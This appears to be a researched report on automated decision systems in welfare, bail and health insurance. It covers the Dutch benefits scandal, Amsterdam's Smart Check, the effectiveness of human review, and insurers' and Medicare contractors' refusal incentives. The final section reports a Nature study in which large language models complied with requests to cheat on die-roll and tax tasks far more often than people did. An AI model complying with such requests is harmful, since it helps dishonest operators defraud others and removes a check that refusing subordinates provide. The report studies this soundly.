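The model helps to explain who came under suspicion. Most of the accused parents were migrants or the children of migrants, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). But officials also opened investigations without the model, examining whole childcare agencies they suspected and stopping the benefit for the agencies' customers as a group. The ministry's published figures on victims do not show how the office selected each one, so it is hard to say how many were selected because of the model.

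The harm was so severe mostly because of the law and the people who applied it. Officials enforcing the full-repayment rule would have ruined parents who had lost a receipt even without the model. Under a proportional rule, a parent wrongly flagged by the same model would have faced an audit and perhaps a small bill. The Council of State, the highest administrative court, held for years that the law required full repayment, and changed its reading only in October 2019. Politicians had demanded a hard line after a fraud by Bulgarian gangs in 2013.

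The model still did harm. It gave foreigners higher risk scores before any official had looked at their papers, and officials received high scores without reasons, so they had little to go on except the suspicion itself. The office could tolerate a poor model partly because almost any parent could turn out to be missing some document, so the rule made nearly every file look like a success. The model probably had more effect on which families suffered than on how much they suffered.

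A parliamentary inquiry concluded in December 2020 that the benefits office, ministers, parliament and the courts had all failed the parents, and the government resigned in January 2021.

### Compensation, six years on

The Pulitzer Center article puts the number of wrongly accused parents at nearly 35,000, but the official count of victims is higher. According to the Ministerie van Financiën's *Voortgangsrapportage Hersteloperatie Toeslagen* (2026), 69,577 people had applied for redress by the end of 2025, and the government had recognised 43,753 parents as victims. About 14,740 of these parents had failed the first quick test and were recognised only after a fuller assessment. Recognised victims receive at least €30,000 and about €40,400 on average, or roughly €1.8 billion in total.

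The government has finished nearly all of these assessments, but it is still handling disputes about them and claims for further losses, such as a house or a job. About 7,400 parents had objections pending in February 2026, according to Rijksoverheid's *Alle gedupeerde ouders hebben de integrale beoordeling doorlopen* (2026). A month later, Rijksoverheid's *Kabinet zet in op verder opschalen van aanvullende schaderoutes* (2026) reported that about 19,000 parents had applied for extra damages and 3,300 had received them. The old damages committee would have needed another 15 years to get through its queue of 9,000 parents, so the government asked them to choose a faster route based on standard amounts.

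The government wants to make every eligible parent an offer by the end of 2027. The most popular route handles about 300 applications a month and needs to handle at least 675, according to Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in*. Standard amounts are quicker to pay, but Joop's opinion piece *Waarom dit geen compensatie is, maar onvolledig rechtsherstel* objects that they do not distinguish a family that was stuck for two years from one stuck for sixteen.

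The cost to the state may still grow. In a judgment published on 25 November 2026, the district court in The Hague held the state liable for harm to the children of one victim, the mother whose wages were seized. In *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*, members of parliament van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti (2026) asked the government about the ruling. De Dagelijkse Standaard reports that the court called the family's case exceptional, so other children cannot automatically rely on the ruling.

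### The ruling against SyRI

The same district court had already stopped another Dutch fraud system, SyRI (System Risk Indication), after civil society groups and two citizens sued. SyRI combined different agencies' records on matters such as tax, benefits, work and housing, and reported people who seemed likely to be committing fraud. The authorities used it in poorer neighbourhoods.

On 5 February 2020 the court ruled that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. It accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim and that governments may use new technology for it. But the state had disclosed neither the risk model nor its indicators, and it did not tell people when the system had reported them. Outsiders therefore could not estimate how many innocent people the system flagged, and the people it flagged could not contest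 the reason. The court also saw a risk of unintended discrimination, because the authorities searched only certain districts. The government did not appeal.

Publishing a model would have addressed much of the court's objection, but it would not have fixed a problem in the data such models learn from.

### When investigations become the training data

A model that predicts fraud usually learns from past investigations, because only investigated cases have a known outcome. Investigators, however, do not choose cases at random. Consider a city with two districts of equal size where 2% of claimants commit fraud, and an agency that can open 1,000 files a year:

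1. Out of habit, investigators open 600 files in the north and 400 in the south. They find about 12 frauds in the north and 8 in the south.
2. A model trained on the total number of frauds per district concludes that the north is riskier, although the rate is 2% in both.
3. If the agency sends all its investigators to the riskier district, they find about 20 frauds in the north and none in the south.
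4. The agency trains the next model on these findings, and the gap between the districts is now larger.

If the agency instead divides its files in proportion to past findings, the 600 to 400 split continues indefinitely. Comparing rates of fraud rather than totals solves the problem in this example. It does not help if investigators search more thoroughly, or judge the same mistake more harshly, when they deal with a group they distrust. Investigating some people at random would give an unbiased estimate, but it means bothering more innocent people.

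None of the cases above shows such a loop running for several rounds. Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair model for welfare applications is good evidence for the first step, and the city was unusually open about it.

### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair model

Amsterdam began designing its Smart Check model in 2019. Caseworkers already screened every application and passed doubtful ones to investigators, who could ask for bank statements or visit a home. More than half of these investigations found nothing wrong. The city hoped the model would flag fewer people and find more errors among them.

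Amsterdam's welfare fraud algorithm, Smart Check, used 15 characteristics, such as an applicant's assets and previous benefits, and left out gender, nationality and age. The city trained it on 3,400 past investigations. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, more than half of these cases were labeled "investigation-worthy", whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in practice. The city also admitted that the label depended on subjective judgment.

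Leaving out nationality did not prevent unequal results. Lighthouse Reports, a journalism group that obtained the test data, calculated these figures for the original model:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
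| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse by the first three measures but Dutch applicants worse by the last, because a flag against a Dutch applicant was more often a mistake. The measures conflict because the groups have different base rates. The figures imply that about 60% of the non-Dutch applicants in this data counted as investigation-worthy, against 47% of the Dutch. When base rates differ, a check that catches the same share of wrongdoers in both groups, and whose flags are equally reliable in both, must wrongly flag a larger share of blameless people in the group with the higher rate. No adjustment to the model can remove this conflict, so the city chose to equalise the second measure, so that each group would carry a similar burden of wrongful investigation.

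The 60% and the 47% may themselves reflect whom earlier caseworkers suspected, and the training data cannot settle that.

The city then reweighted the training data so that non-Western applicants with real errors counted for less and Western applicants with real errors counted for more. In tests, the gap in wrongful flags between the two groups nearly disappeared.

In 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the corrected model. An employee checked each result, according to the city's entry in the Algoritmeregister, the Dutch government's public register of algorithms. The model flagged more people than before and was hardly better at finding cases worth investigating. It was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than others, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. It flagged too many people because the city had set the threshold using data with far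 too many suspicious cases, and the city could have raised that threshold. The reversed bias is harder to explain, though chance may have played a part because the pilot was small. Accounts also disagree on whether caseworkers screened the same applications in parallel, so the comparison between the model and caseworkers is less certain.

The project team wanted another year of testing, but Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible, stopped the pilot in November 2023. He later said he would have found it very difficult to justify a model with an enormous bias. The city estimates that it had spent about €535,000 on the project. A council of benefit recipients and their advocates had advised against it in March 2022, arguing that screening everyone was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

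Amsterdam handled this much better than the other agencies because it tested for bias, published its methods and stopped before many people were affected. But it found the problem only by trying the model on real applicants. Hilde Weerts, who researches fairness in algorithms, says in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination* that you can only really establish discrimination once it has occurred.

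Stopping the pilot did not end the unfairness either. Caseworkers are screening the applications again, and the city's tests had shown that they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. The city has promised a report on their biases but has postponed it several times.

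## Does human review catch the machine's mistakes?

Institutions that automate a decision usually promise that a person will check it. HMRC, for example, says that its staff made every decision to suspend child benefit. The value of this check depends on how many of the system's errors the reviewers correct and how many correct outputs they overturn.

### A formula for review

Suppose a system gives the wrong output in a share e of cases. Reviewers correct a share d of these errors and wrongly overturn a share w of the correct outputs. Then

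final error rate = e(1 − d) + (1 − e)w

If a system makes 10,000 decisions with an error rate (e) of 10%, it makes 1,000 errors. Reviewers who correct 30% of those errors (d) fix 300 and leave 700. If they also wrongly overturn 2% of the 9,000 correct outputs (w), they add 180 errors. The total is 880, so review reduces the error rate only from 10% to 8.8%.

| System's error rate (e) | Errors corrected (d) | Correct outputs overturned (w) | Final error rate |
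|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30% | 2% | 8.8% |
| 10% | 80% | 2% | 3.8% |
| 10% | 30% | 5% | 11.5% |
| 2% | 30% | 2% | 3.4% |

Review reduces the number of errors only if ed is greater than (1 − e)w. If a system errs in 10% of cases, reviewers must be more than nine times as likely to overturn a wrong output as a correct one. If it errs in 2%, they must be more than 49 times as likely. The reviewers in the last row therefore make a good system worse, although they improve a poor one.

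A value of 30% for d is not too pessimistic. In HMRC's pilot, even experienced staff with payroll records cleared only 27% of the wrongly flagged claimants before any payment stopped.

The formula counts every error equally, but an agency may reasonably care more about a false accusation than a missed overpayment. It also assumes that reviewers see all the outputs. In fraud checks they usually see only the flagged cases, so they cannot correct the cases the system wrongly left unflagged.

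### Following the machine too much or too little

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should raise doubt. Psychologists first studied it closely among airline pilots, who sometimes relied on automatic cues instead of checking their other instruments. It can lead people to act on a wrong recommendation, or to overlook a problem because the system raised no alarm. The opposite tendency is algorithm aversion, in which people who have seen a system make mistakes ignore it even when it is more accurate than they are. In the formula, automation bias lowers d and algorithm aversion raises w.

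*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) reviews earlier research on automation bias, which is relying on a system too much, and algorithm aversion, which is relying on it too little. People rely on a system more when tasks are complex or time is short, and less when they have to answer publicly for a decision. Researchers have found automation bias mostly in tasks such as flying or medical diagnosis, where there is a fact to discover. They have found algorithm aversion mostly in forecasts of human behaviour, where any forecaster will often be wrong. Many government decisions depend on such forecasts, so we should not assume that officials will always defer to a score.

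In an experiment on public-sector decisions, participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence. They were no more likely to follow the prediction when it was attributed to an algorithm than when it was attributed to a human expert. A second experiment also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more inclined to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert. A later replication with Dutch civil servants, shortly after the childcare benefits scandal, did not find this pattern, perhaps because the scandal had made officials more alert to such bias.

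If reviewers behave like the participants in the second experiment, d is lower for some groups than for others. An agency could then report a decent average d while its reviewers let through most of the errors against a minority.

### What experiments on combined decisions found

The broadest evidence comes from *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, the AI did alone and the two did together. In over 95% of cases, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

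People working with AI performed 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Where people were better than the AI, the combination beat both, by 0.46. Where the AI was better, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54 compared with the AI alone.

One set of experiments in the sample illustrates the difference well, because the researchers used the same design and an equally accurate AI for several tasks:

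| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% correct | 55% correct | 69% correct |
| Classifying images of birds | 73% correct | 81% correct | 90% correct |

By the formula, participants must have corrected at least 63% of the AI's errors on the bird images, since the error rate fell from 27% to 10%. On the hotel reviews, the error rate rose from 27% to 31%. If participants corrected 30% of the AI's errors there, they also overturned about 17% of its correct answers. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the machine.

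Two popular remedies, having the AI explain its answer and having it state its confidence, had no significant effect on average. A more promising idea is to give people and the AI only the parts of a task that each does better, but only three of the experiments tried this with a fixed division of labour, and their average gain was too uncertain to count as a finding.

Most of these experiments tested systems much weaker than the language models institutions are buying today. If the pattern holds, human review will lower accuracy in more institutions as systems improve, as it did with the hotel reviews. The sample also includes many laboratory tasks done by students and paid online workers, who have less experience and less at stake than a caseworker.

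### When staff did catch the errors

Some of the best evidence in favour of human review comes from a technical fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Call workers at the county's child welfare hotline decide whether to investigate a report of abuse or neglect. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that scores each case from 1 to 20 using government records. If a child's predicted risk of removal from home scored 18 or more, a worker needed a supervisor's approval to close the case without an investigation.

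The county later discovered that the tool had shown some wrong scores because some database queries had been returning zeros. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the correct scores and compared them with what the workers had done. Running this as an experiment would have been unethical because it would have meant deliberately showing false scores in real abuse cases. Their data cover 11,802 reports in which workers had a real choice, from before and after the tool was introduced.

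The workers did use the tool. They still investigated about 45% of reports, but shifted towards the high-scoring ones. For cases whose correct score for risk of removal was 18 or more, the investigation rate rose from 58% to 71%.

Workers also corrected the scores, most clearly when they were too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, workers investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the others. Their suspicions were mostly sound, since after investigation the county opened a case for more than half of the families whose score had been too low, compared with 15% of the others in that range.

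The results for scores that were too high are weaker. Workers investigated 66% of all the cases that the tool marked as needing a supervisor's approval to close, and 57% of those it had marked by mistake. So they overrode 43% of the wrong flags, but also up to 34% of the correct ones. Using that 34% as w would be unfair, because workers have to consider more than the score, and a correct score does not always call for an investigation. Still, the gap between 43% and 34% is modest. With a more rigorous statistical method, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2022) found a slight automation bias in the cases that needed a supervisor's approval, though workers still overrode most of the mistaken recommendations. They also found that racial and socioeconomic disparities were substantially smaller in the workers' decisions than they would have been under the algorithm alone.

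De-Arteaga and colleagues attribute the good results partly to the workers' access to the original call and the full records, which still showed the family history that the tool had missed. The workers also had time to look at them and had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. The study cannot show which of these factors mattered most. One worry is that workers hired after 2016 may never have practised without the score.

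Later evidence from the same field suggests that staff may be too independent for the tool to make much difference. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) analysed transcripts of caseworkers' discussions in Douglas County, Colorado. Caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low scores and disregarded those in the middle. When they disagreed with a score, they objected that the algorithm put too much weight on old records and lacked context, and they rarely changed their decision to match it. These objections are often fair, but a caseworker who was wrong could raise them too, and the transcripts do not show which caseworkers were right.

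### Would people decide better on their own?

Human review makes the most sense when the reviewers have good judgment to contribute. Bail hearings are the standard test, because judges must predict what defendants will do if released, and researchers can later see whether those released missed court or committed a new crime.

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, trained an algorithm on cases from New York City. Judges had released 48.5% of the 1% of defendants it rated riskiest. Of those released, 56.3% missed court and 62.7% were arrested again.

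There is an obvious difficulty in comparing judges with an algorithm. Nobody knows what the jailed defendants would have done if a judge had released them, so nobody can check the algorithm's predictions for them. Kleinberg and colleagues got around this by using the fact that some judges are stricter than others:

1. They started with the defendants whom lenient judges had released, whose behaviour is known.
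2. They let the algorithm choose which of these people to jail as well, in order of predicted risk, until it matched a stricter judge's jailing rate.
3. They compared the crime that remained with the crime under the stricter judge.

The algorithm could match a stricter judge's reduction in crime by jailing about 48% as many additional people. The stricter judges had jailed additional people from across the whole range of predicted risk, rather than the riskiest of the remaining defendants. The researchers concluded that judges treat "noise" in a case as useful information.

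One objection, which Kleinberg and colleagues discuss, is that judges may have aims other than minimising the outcome the algorithm predicts. A judge may care more about violent crime than about a missed court date, for example. A more practical objection is that the result is a simulation. Fogliato and colleagues cite studies of risk tools that courts have introduced, which suggest that the hoped-for reductions in jailing rarely occur, largely because judges vary so much in whether they follow the tool.

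*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial in which a judge in Dane County, Wisconsin, received a risk assessment for a random selection of arrested people and decided the other cases without one. The tool scored age and nine facts about criminal history, then recommended either release on a signature or cash bail. The judge disagreed with the recommendation in roughly 30% of cases. Seeing it raised agreement by only 5.6 percentage points and did not make the judge's decisions significantly more accurate. Following the tool in every case would have been worse than letting the judge decide alone, mainly because it would have required cash bail from more people who would not have offended. A large language model deciding the same cases by itself also did worse than the judge. The model did not advise the judge, so this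 result does not show whether a judge would have spotted its errors.

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied bail judges who could override an algorithm in their daily work. They found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of these judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10% beat the algorithm on accuracy and fairness. These judges made more use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked and were less likely to overreact to striking events.

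The two studies may conflict less than they seem to. Angelova and colleagues compare each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate, so neither side gains or loses by being more lenient overall. In the Wisconsin comparison, the tool's harshness affects the result. Most released defendants do not reoffend, so a harsh tool will make many mistakes even if it ranks people fairly well. The Wisconsin tool is also a simple points system, while the New York one learned from a large set of past cases. On balance, it seems to us that a good algorithm ranks defendants better than most judges do, and that a minority of judges could improve on it. The evidence does not support the claim that unaided people generally decide better, or that every risk tool is better than a judge.

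### Does required oversight make matters worse?

The best-known case against relying on human review is Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), which surveys 41 policies that call for it and argues that they have two flaws. First, people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect of them. Second, the policies as a result make it easier to adopt flawed systems, because an agency can answer criticism by pointing out that a person makes the final decision. When something goes wrong, the blame tends to fall on the employee who approved the output rather than on the managers and vendors who chose and built the system.

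HMRC's statement about its staff fits this description quite well, because without the early payroll check they had little way to recognise a false flag.

The best reply to Green is that review sometimes works, and that removing it can be much worse. Allegheny's workers found high-risk families that the tool had missed. Michigan's fraud findings were wrong less often when staff were involved. A reviewer can also listen to an explanation that no database contains, such as that a road sign was missing. So a poor human check could be worth keeping, at least until the agency has something better.

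This reply is convincing against abolishing review, but Green does not propose that. He wants agencies to justify using an algorithm for a particular decision, produce evidence that the planned oversight works, and then obtain public approval before they start. The remaining disagreement is about what to presume when there is no evidence. Allegheny County could not have shown that its workers corrected scores without keeping detailed records and letting outside researchers study a fault it could have kept quiet. Few of the agencies described so far could show as much. Because results vary so much between settings, the burden of proof seems to belong with the agency.

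The critique is weaker where a system only advises staff who were already making the decision competently, because their judgment was the original procedure and the agency did not add it to make the software acceptable.

### When review works

Chin and colleagues describe control as a loop of sensing what is happening, deciding what to do and intervening. The loop also needs enough capacity, and the people running it need goals that fit the purpose. Human reviewers can fail at any of these points.

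Reviewers need time to catch mistakes. *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (Ford School, 2025) quotes Green's explanation that oversight fails in practice because overseers "are on a tight schedule" and have many cases to get through. An insurance company's doctor who signs a refusal within seconds, or an officer who approves a target that quickly, is not meaningfully reviewing the decision. Agencies often automate because they have too few staff, so review time is usually the first thing they cut.

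Reviewers also need information that does not come from the system itself. Allegheny's workers had the call and the full records, HMRC's experienced staff had payroll data, and the successful minority of bail judges used facts the algorithm lacked. The officials in the Dutch benefits office had a high score without reasons. The pooled experiments suggest that the system's own explanation is a poor substitute. It usually rests on the same data as the output, so if those data are wrong, the explanation can be clear and still mislead. Another common proposal is to ask reviewers to record their own view before they see the recommendation, but Fogliato and colleagues report mixed results.

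Reviewers need real authority to overrule the software, and that authority must be reasonably easy to use. Allegheny's workers showed signs of automation bias where they needed a supervisor's approval to overrule it. Review is also pointless, however careful the reviewer is, when the rule leaves no room for individual circumstances, as with Dutch traffic fines. A legal right to human review is therefore worth little if the reviewer can only confirm that the software applied the rule correctly.

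Finally, reviewers should not suffer for overruling the system. A judge who releases a defendant against the algorithm's advice will be blamed if that person commits a crime, while a judge who followed the advice can point to it. The economist Alex Albright studied bail decisions in Kentucky, where judges received recommendations in some cases but not in others. A recommendation of leniency increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40% in marginal cases. *Who decides?* (McKay 2025) explains that adding recommendations changed judges' decisions even when the underlying predictions stayed the same, which suggests that the advice mattered partly because it protected judges from blame.

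Public scrutiny does not ensure that reviewers catch the machine's mistakes. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, then soon returned to normal. The share of defendants who missed court or reoffended changed little. This qualifies the older finding that public accountability reduces automation bias. Accountability for the quality of a decision probably helps, but voters mostly hear about defendants who are released and then commit crimes.

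These conditions are not sufficient. Most of the bail judges studied overrode the algorithm badly, even though they had information of their own and clear authority to overrule it. An agency therefore has to measure its reviewers' performance, as Amsterdam did when it tested its caseworkers as well as its model. The override rate alone is not enough. In the example at the start, reviewers change 480 of 10,000 outputs, and 180 of those changes are mistakes. The agency would see an override rate of 4.8%, which looks like healthy independence, but not that more than a third of the overrides were wrong. To find that out, it would have to re-examine a random sample of cases, including those in which the reviewer agreed with the system.

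## How do people misuse automated decisions on purpose?

In deliberate misuse, an automated decision system serves its operator's aim at the expense of the people it judges, so a wrong output may benefit the operator. Better data and more careful reviewers are of limited help, because the operator has little reason to pay for them. By contrast, HMRC gained nothing by cutting off families who lived in Britain, and it changed its procedure within weeks of learning what had happened.

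Misuse is often hard to tell from error, since a wrongful refusal looks the same to the recipient either way. Robodebt is near the boundary between the two, because some officials knew that the rule was unlawful. The most useful evidence is usually who gains from the mistakes and what the operator does after learning about them. People abused this kind of power long before computers, so it matters in each case how much the automation added to the abuse.

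### Refusing claims in bulk

American health insurers keep part of the premium money they do not spend on care, so they have a reason to refuse claims with or without software. Cigna, one of the largest, built a system called PxDx that compares the diagnosis on a claim with the tests and treatments the company accepts for that diagnosis. If they do not match, a Cigna doctor can refuse payment on medical grounds without opening the patient's file. In 2023 ProPublica reported from company documents that Cigna's doctors had refused more than 300,000 claims this way in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

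At that speed, 300,000 refusals take 100 hours of doctors' time. At five minutes per file, they would take 25,000 hours, or about 70 doctors working full time for the two months. Without the software, Cigna would probably not have found it worthwhile to refuse many of the smaller claims on medical grounds.

Cigna rejects the accusation. It has said that the system checks the coding of common, low-cost procedures, and that the check happens after treatment, so nobody goes without care because of it. But the patient may then have to pay the bill. A mismatch can be a good reason to refuse a claim, and the 1.2 seconds do not show how many refusals were wrong, but they do suggest that no doctor exercised medical judgment in most of these cases. Two Cigna members have sued in California on this ground, and The Hospitalist reports their argument that state insurance rules require a "thorough, fair,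 and objective" review of each claim.

PBS reported, citing federal data, that insurers denied more than 49 million claims in 2021 and that customers appealed roughly 98,000 of those denials, or about one in 500. An insurer that can refuse a claim in a second and rarely has to defend the refusal has little financial reason to review claims more carefully.

### nH Predict and the one per cent target

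UnitedHealth, the largest American health insurer, uses a program called nH Predict to estimate how long a patient will need care in a nursing facility after leaving hospital. Former patients and the heirs of deceased patients say that the company ended patients' coverage based on the program's estimates instead of doctors' decisions. Their lawsuit, *Estate of Gene B. Lokken et al. v. UnitedHealth Group Inc* (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, 2026), rests mainly on the company's insurance documents, which stated that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would decide claims.

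UnitedHealth replies that the case starts from a "faulty premise" because nH Predict is "a guide" and does not make coverage decisions.

There is some evidence against UnitedHealth, but it is inconclusive. In October 2024, a US Senate investigation found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-hospital care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and its software, nH Predict, in 2019. Because UnitedHealth began using the contractor and the software at the same time, the increase cannot be attributed to the software alone. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29*, the health news outlet STAT reported that managers set staff a goal of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the length the algorithm projected.

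If STAT is right, the target probably did more harm than the algorithm. For a patient with a projected stay of 20 days, a 1% margin is less than five hours. An employee who has to meet that target for each patient cannot allow for a slow recovery, whatever the company calls the tool. If the target applied to an employee's average over many patients, it would leave more room for slow recoveries, because short stays could offset long ones.

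The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota has not yet decided whether the allegations are true. Judge John Tunheim dismissed several claims because federal law overrides them, but allowed two contract claims to proceed. In March 2026 the court ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents on the program's purpose, the savings the company expected, staff incentives and the work of the company's internal AI review board. UnitedHealth does not have to disclose the program's source code, data or rules. At a hearing on 1 September, the court let UnitedHealth amend its answer and gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to name their experts.

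The software gives the insurer some deniability. An insurer that told its doctors to end coverage after 17 days would leave a clear record of the instruction, but one that gives them an estimate and separately rewards them for staying close to it can truthfully say that a person made each decision. The plaintiffs sued in November 2023 and were still arguing three years later over how the estimate was used.

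### Medicare pays contractors for refusals

Medicare is the federal health insurance programme for people aged 65 and over and some younger disabled people. Under traditional Medicare, doctors rarely need the programme's permission before treating a patient. On 1 January 2026 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, began a six-year trial called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. Six technology companies now review requests for more than a dozen services that CMS considers prone to waste or fraud, such as steroid injections for back pain. A doctor can treat the patient without asking first, but the company that would have reviewed the request then reviews the bill before Medicare pays it.

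The contractors that normally review Medicare claims receive the cost of their reviews. WISeR contractors earn a share of the spending they prevent. CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* explains the calculation for a refused request:

1. CMS takes the average amount Medicare spends on the service in that region.
2. It applies a discount, the contractor's payment rate and an adjustment for the quality of the contractor's work.
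3. It pays the result once per patient for a given service, however many times the doctor resubmits the request.
4. It pays nothing if the doctor succeeds on resubmission, and it can take the money back if an appeal succeeds.

The contractor therefore earns nothing for an approval. It earns a fee for a wrongful refusal only if the doctor and patient give up, and otherwise has to do a second review. So the payment rule rewards wrongful refusals to the extent that people do not contest them. HEALTH CARE un-covered's *New More Perfect Union Video Exposes How AI Is Being Used*, a post in an advocacy newsletter, quotes a warning from CMS's actuary that contractors had "an incentive to deny as many claims as possible".

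CMS points out that a licensed clinician must review every refusal, and that it audits the contractors and lowers their pay for inaccurate or late decisions. The pay cut appears to be small. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group that sued for the programme's records, found that low quality scores reduce payments by only 5 to 10%. A contractor that earned the same fee on each of 1,000 refusals and then lost 10% of every fee would need only 112 more paid refusals to earn as much as before. The threat of losing the contract is probably a stronger deterrent, and CMS can also withhold payment altogether.

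The records released so far cover only the first three months, when a rushed start caused much of the trouble. In that time, two of the contractors refused more than 20,000 requests, and one of them, Virtix, refused more than it approved. HEALTH CARE un-covered's *AI Gatekeepers in Medicare* reports that officials estimated 62% of requests in Texas were approved at the first attempt. Cohere Health, the contractor there, responds that its technology is "never used to deny care but rather to automate approvals".

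The Paragon Health Institute, a think tank that supports the trial, compares it with Medicare Advantage, the private alternative to traditional Medicare, where insurers refused 6.4% of requests in 2023. WISeR covers only services that CMS already suspected, so a higher refusal rate is to be expected. Paragon also notes that patients and doctors appealed under 12% of the Medicare Advantage refusals, and that more than 80% of those appeals succeeded, mostly because the doctor had left out paperwork. It takes the low appeal rate as a sign that the system works. But some patients who did not appeal were ill, did not know they could, or paid for the treatment themselves, and nobody has checked how many of the refusals were right.

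The best evidence of the trial's effect is a research letter by Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*, which compared the six states with the rest of the country before and after the launch. HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026) reports that in the first six months, steroid injections in the spine fell by 15.0% relative to the other states, and the other targeted services by 19.5%. Services that needed no approval did not change significantly, according to TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash*, so the approval rule is the likely cause of the declines. Neprash said that they could not yet tell whether the care patients no longer received was wasteful or necessary.

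It is still unclear whether WISeR is misuse. Medicare does pay for useless procedures, and ending those payments serves patients as well as taxpayers. The delays are better documented than the wrongful refusals. *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* (Hanson, 2026) describes a survey of 16 hospitals in Washington state, where approval alone took four to eight weeks for procedures that patients used to get in about two weeks. It also reports that CMS sent letters confronting four of the six contractors between January and March. The agency complained of "denial patterns that raise questions" at Virtix and threatened to withhold money from Innovaccer, the contractor in Ohio, whose website for doctors was still not working. CMS would probably not have sent these letters if it simply wanted refusals.

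Genzeon, the New Jersey contractor, took responsibility for a backlog of 459 cases and said it had fixed most of the causes. Zyter, in Arizona, blamed a late start and said its technical problems had not affected clinical reviews. Innovaccer had warned CMS a month before the launch that its software was unfinished, and planned to approve every request until the software was ready. Innovaccer could not earn anything from refusals while it did so, which means at least one contractor gave a working launch priority over its fees.

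AI may have added very little. An engineer at one of the contractors told Think Global Health that it performs much like the text-analysis software insurers have used for decades, and that people make the final decisions. If so, the main danger comes from the payment rule, which would give the same incentive to a company that employed only nurses. AI did help to justify the arrangement, since CMS chose companies for their experience with it and expected it to speed up reviews. In May 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, concluded in *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026) that CMS should have submitted the programme to Congress before it took effect. In June a House committee voted to cut off the programme's funding, but the bill stalled. In July the Senate voted 50 to 46 against taking up a resolution to repeal the programme.

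### Do people cheat more when a machine does it for them?

A manager who sets a target for rehabilitation stays can cause care to be refused without telling anyone to refuse it. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) tested whether this kind of distance makes people more willing to cheat, in 13 studies with more than 8,000 participants.

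Most of the studies used a standard test of honesty. Participants saw the result of a die roll and reported it, and a higher report earned them more money. Some participants reported the rolls themselves. Others had a program report for them, and the researchers varied how these participants could instruct it.

| How the participant gave instructions | Approximate share who stayed honest |
|---|---|
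| No program: participants reported the rolls themselves | 95% |
| Wrote an explicit rule for what to report for each roll | 75% |
| Chose the examples from which the program would learn | 50% |
| Set the program's goal, on a scale from accuracy to profit | 12–16% |

To cheat with an explicit rule, a participant has to write something like "if the die shows 1, report 6". Those who set a goal only had to move a control towards profit, and the program decided what to report. Participants were less honest when the instructions were vaguer, whether they had to use the program or could choose to. This is probably because people want the money but also want to think of themselves as honest, and a vague instruction lets them have both.

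Other studies in the series compared how people and large language models respond to requests to cheat. Participants wrote the requests in ordinary language, and did not consistently ask the models to cheat more than they asked people to. But when the request was for outright cheating on the die rolls, about 90% of the models' responses complied fully, compared with about 40% of people's. In a similar task about declaring income for tax, the figures were about 60% and 25%.

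The second finding seems more important for institutions. Dishonest superiors have always depended on subordinates, some of whom refuse, leak or complain, as Colleen Taylor did over Robodebt. A program that complies more readily weakens that check. Warnings reduced the models' compliance, and the most effective was a specific ban on cheating in the task, placed in the user's instructions. But a dishonest operator controls those instructions and would leave the ban out.

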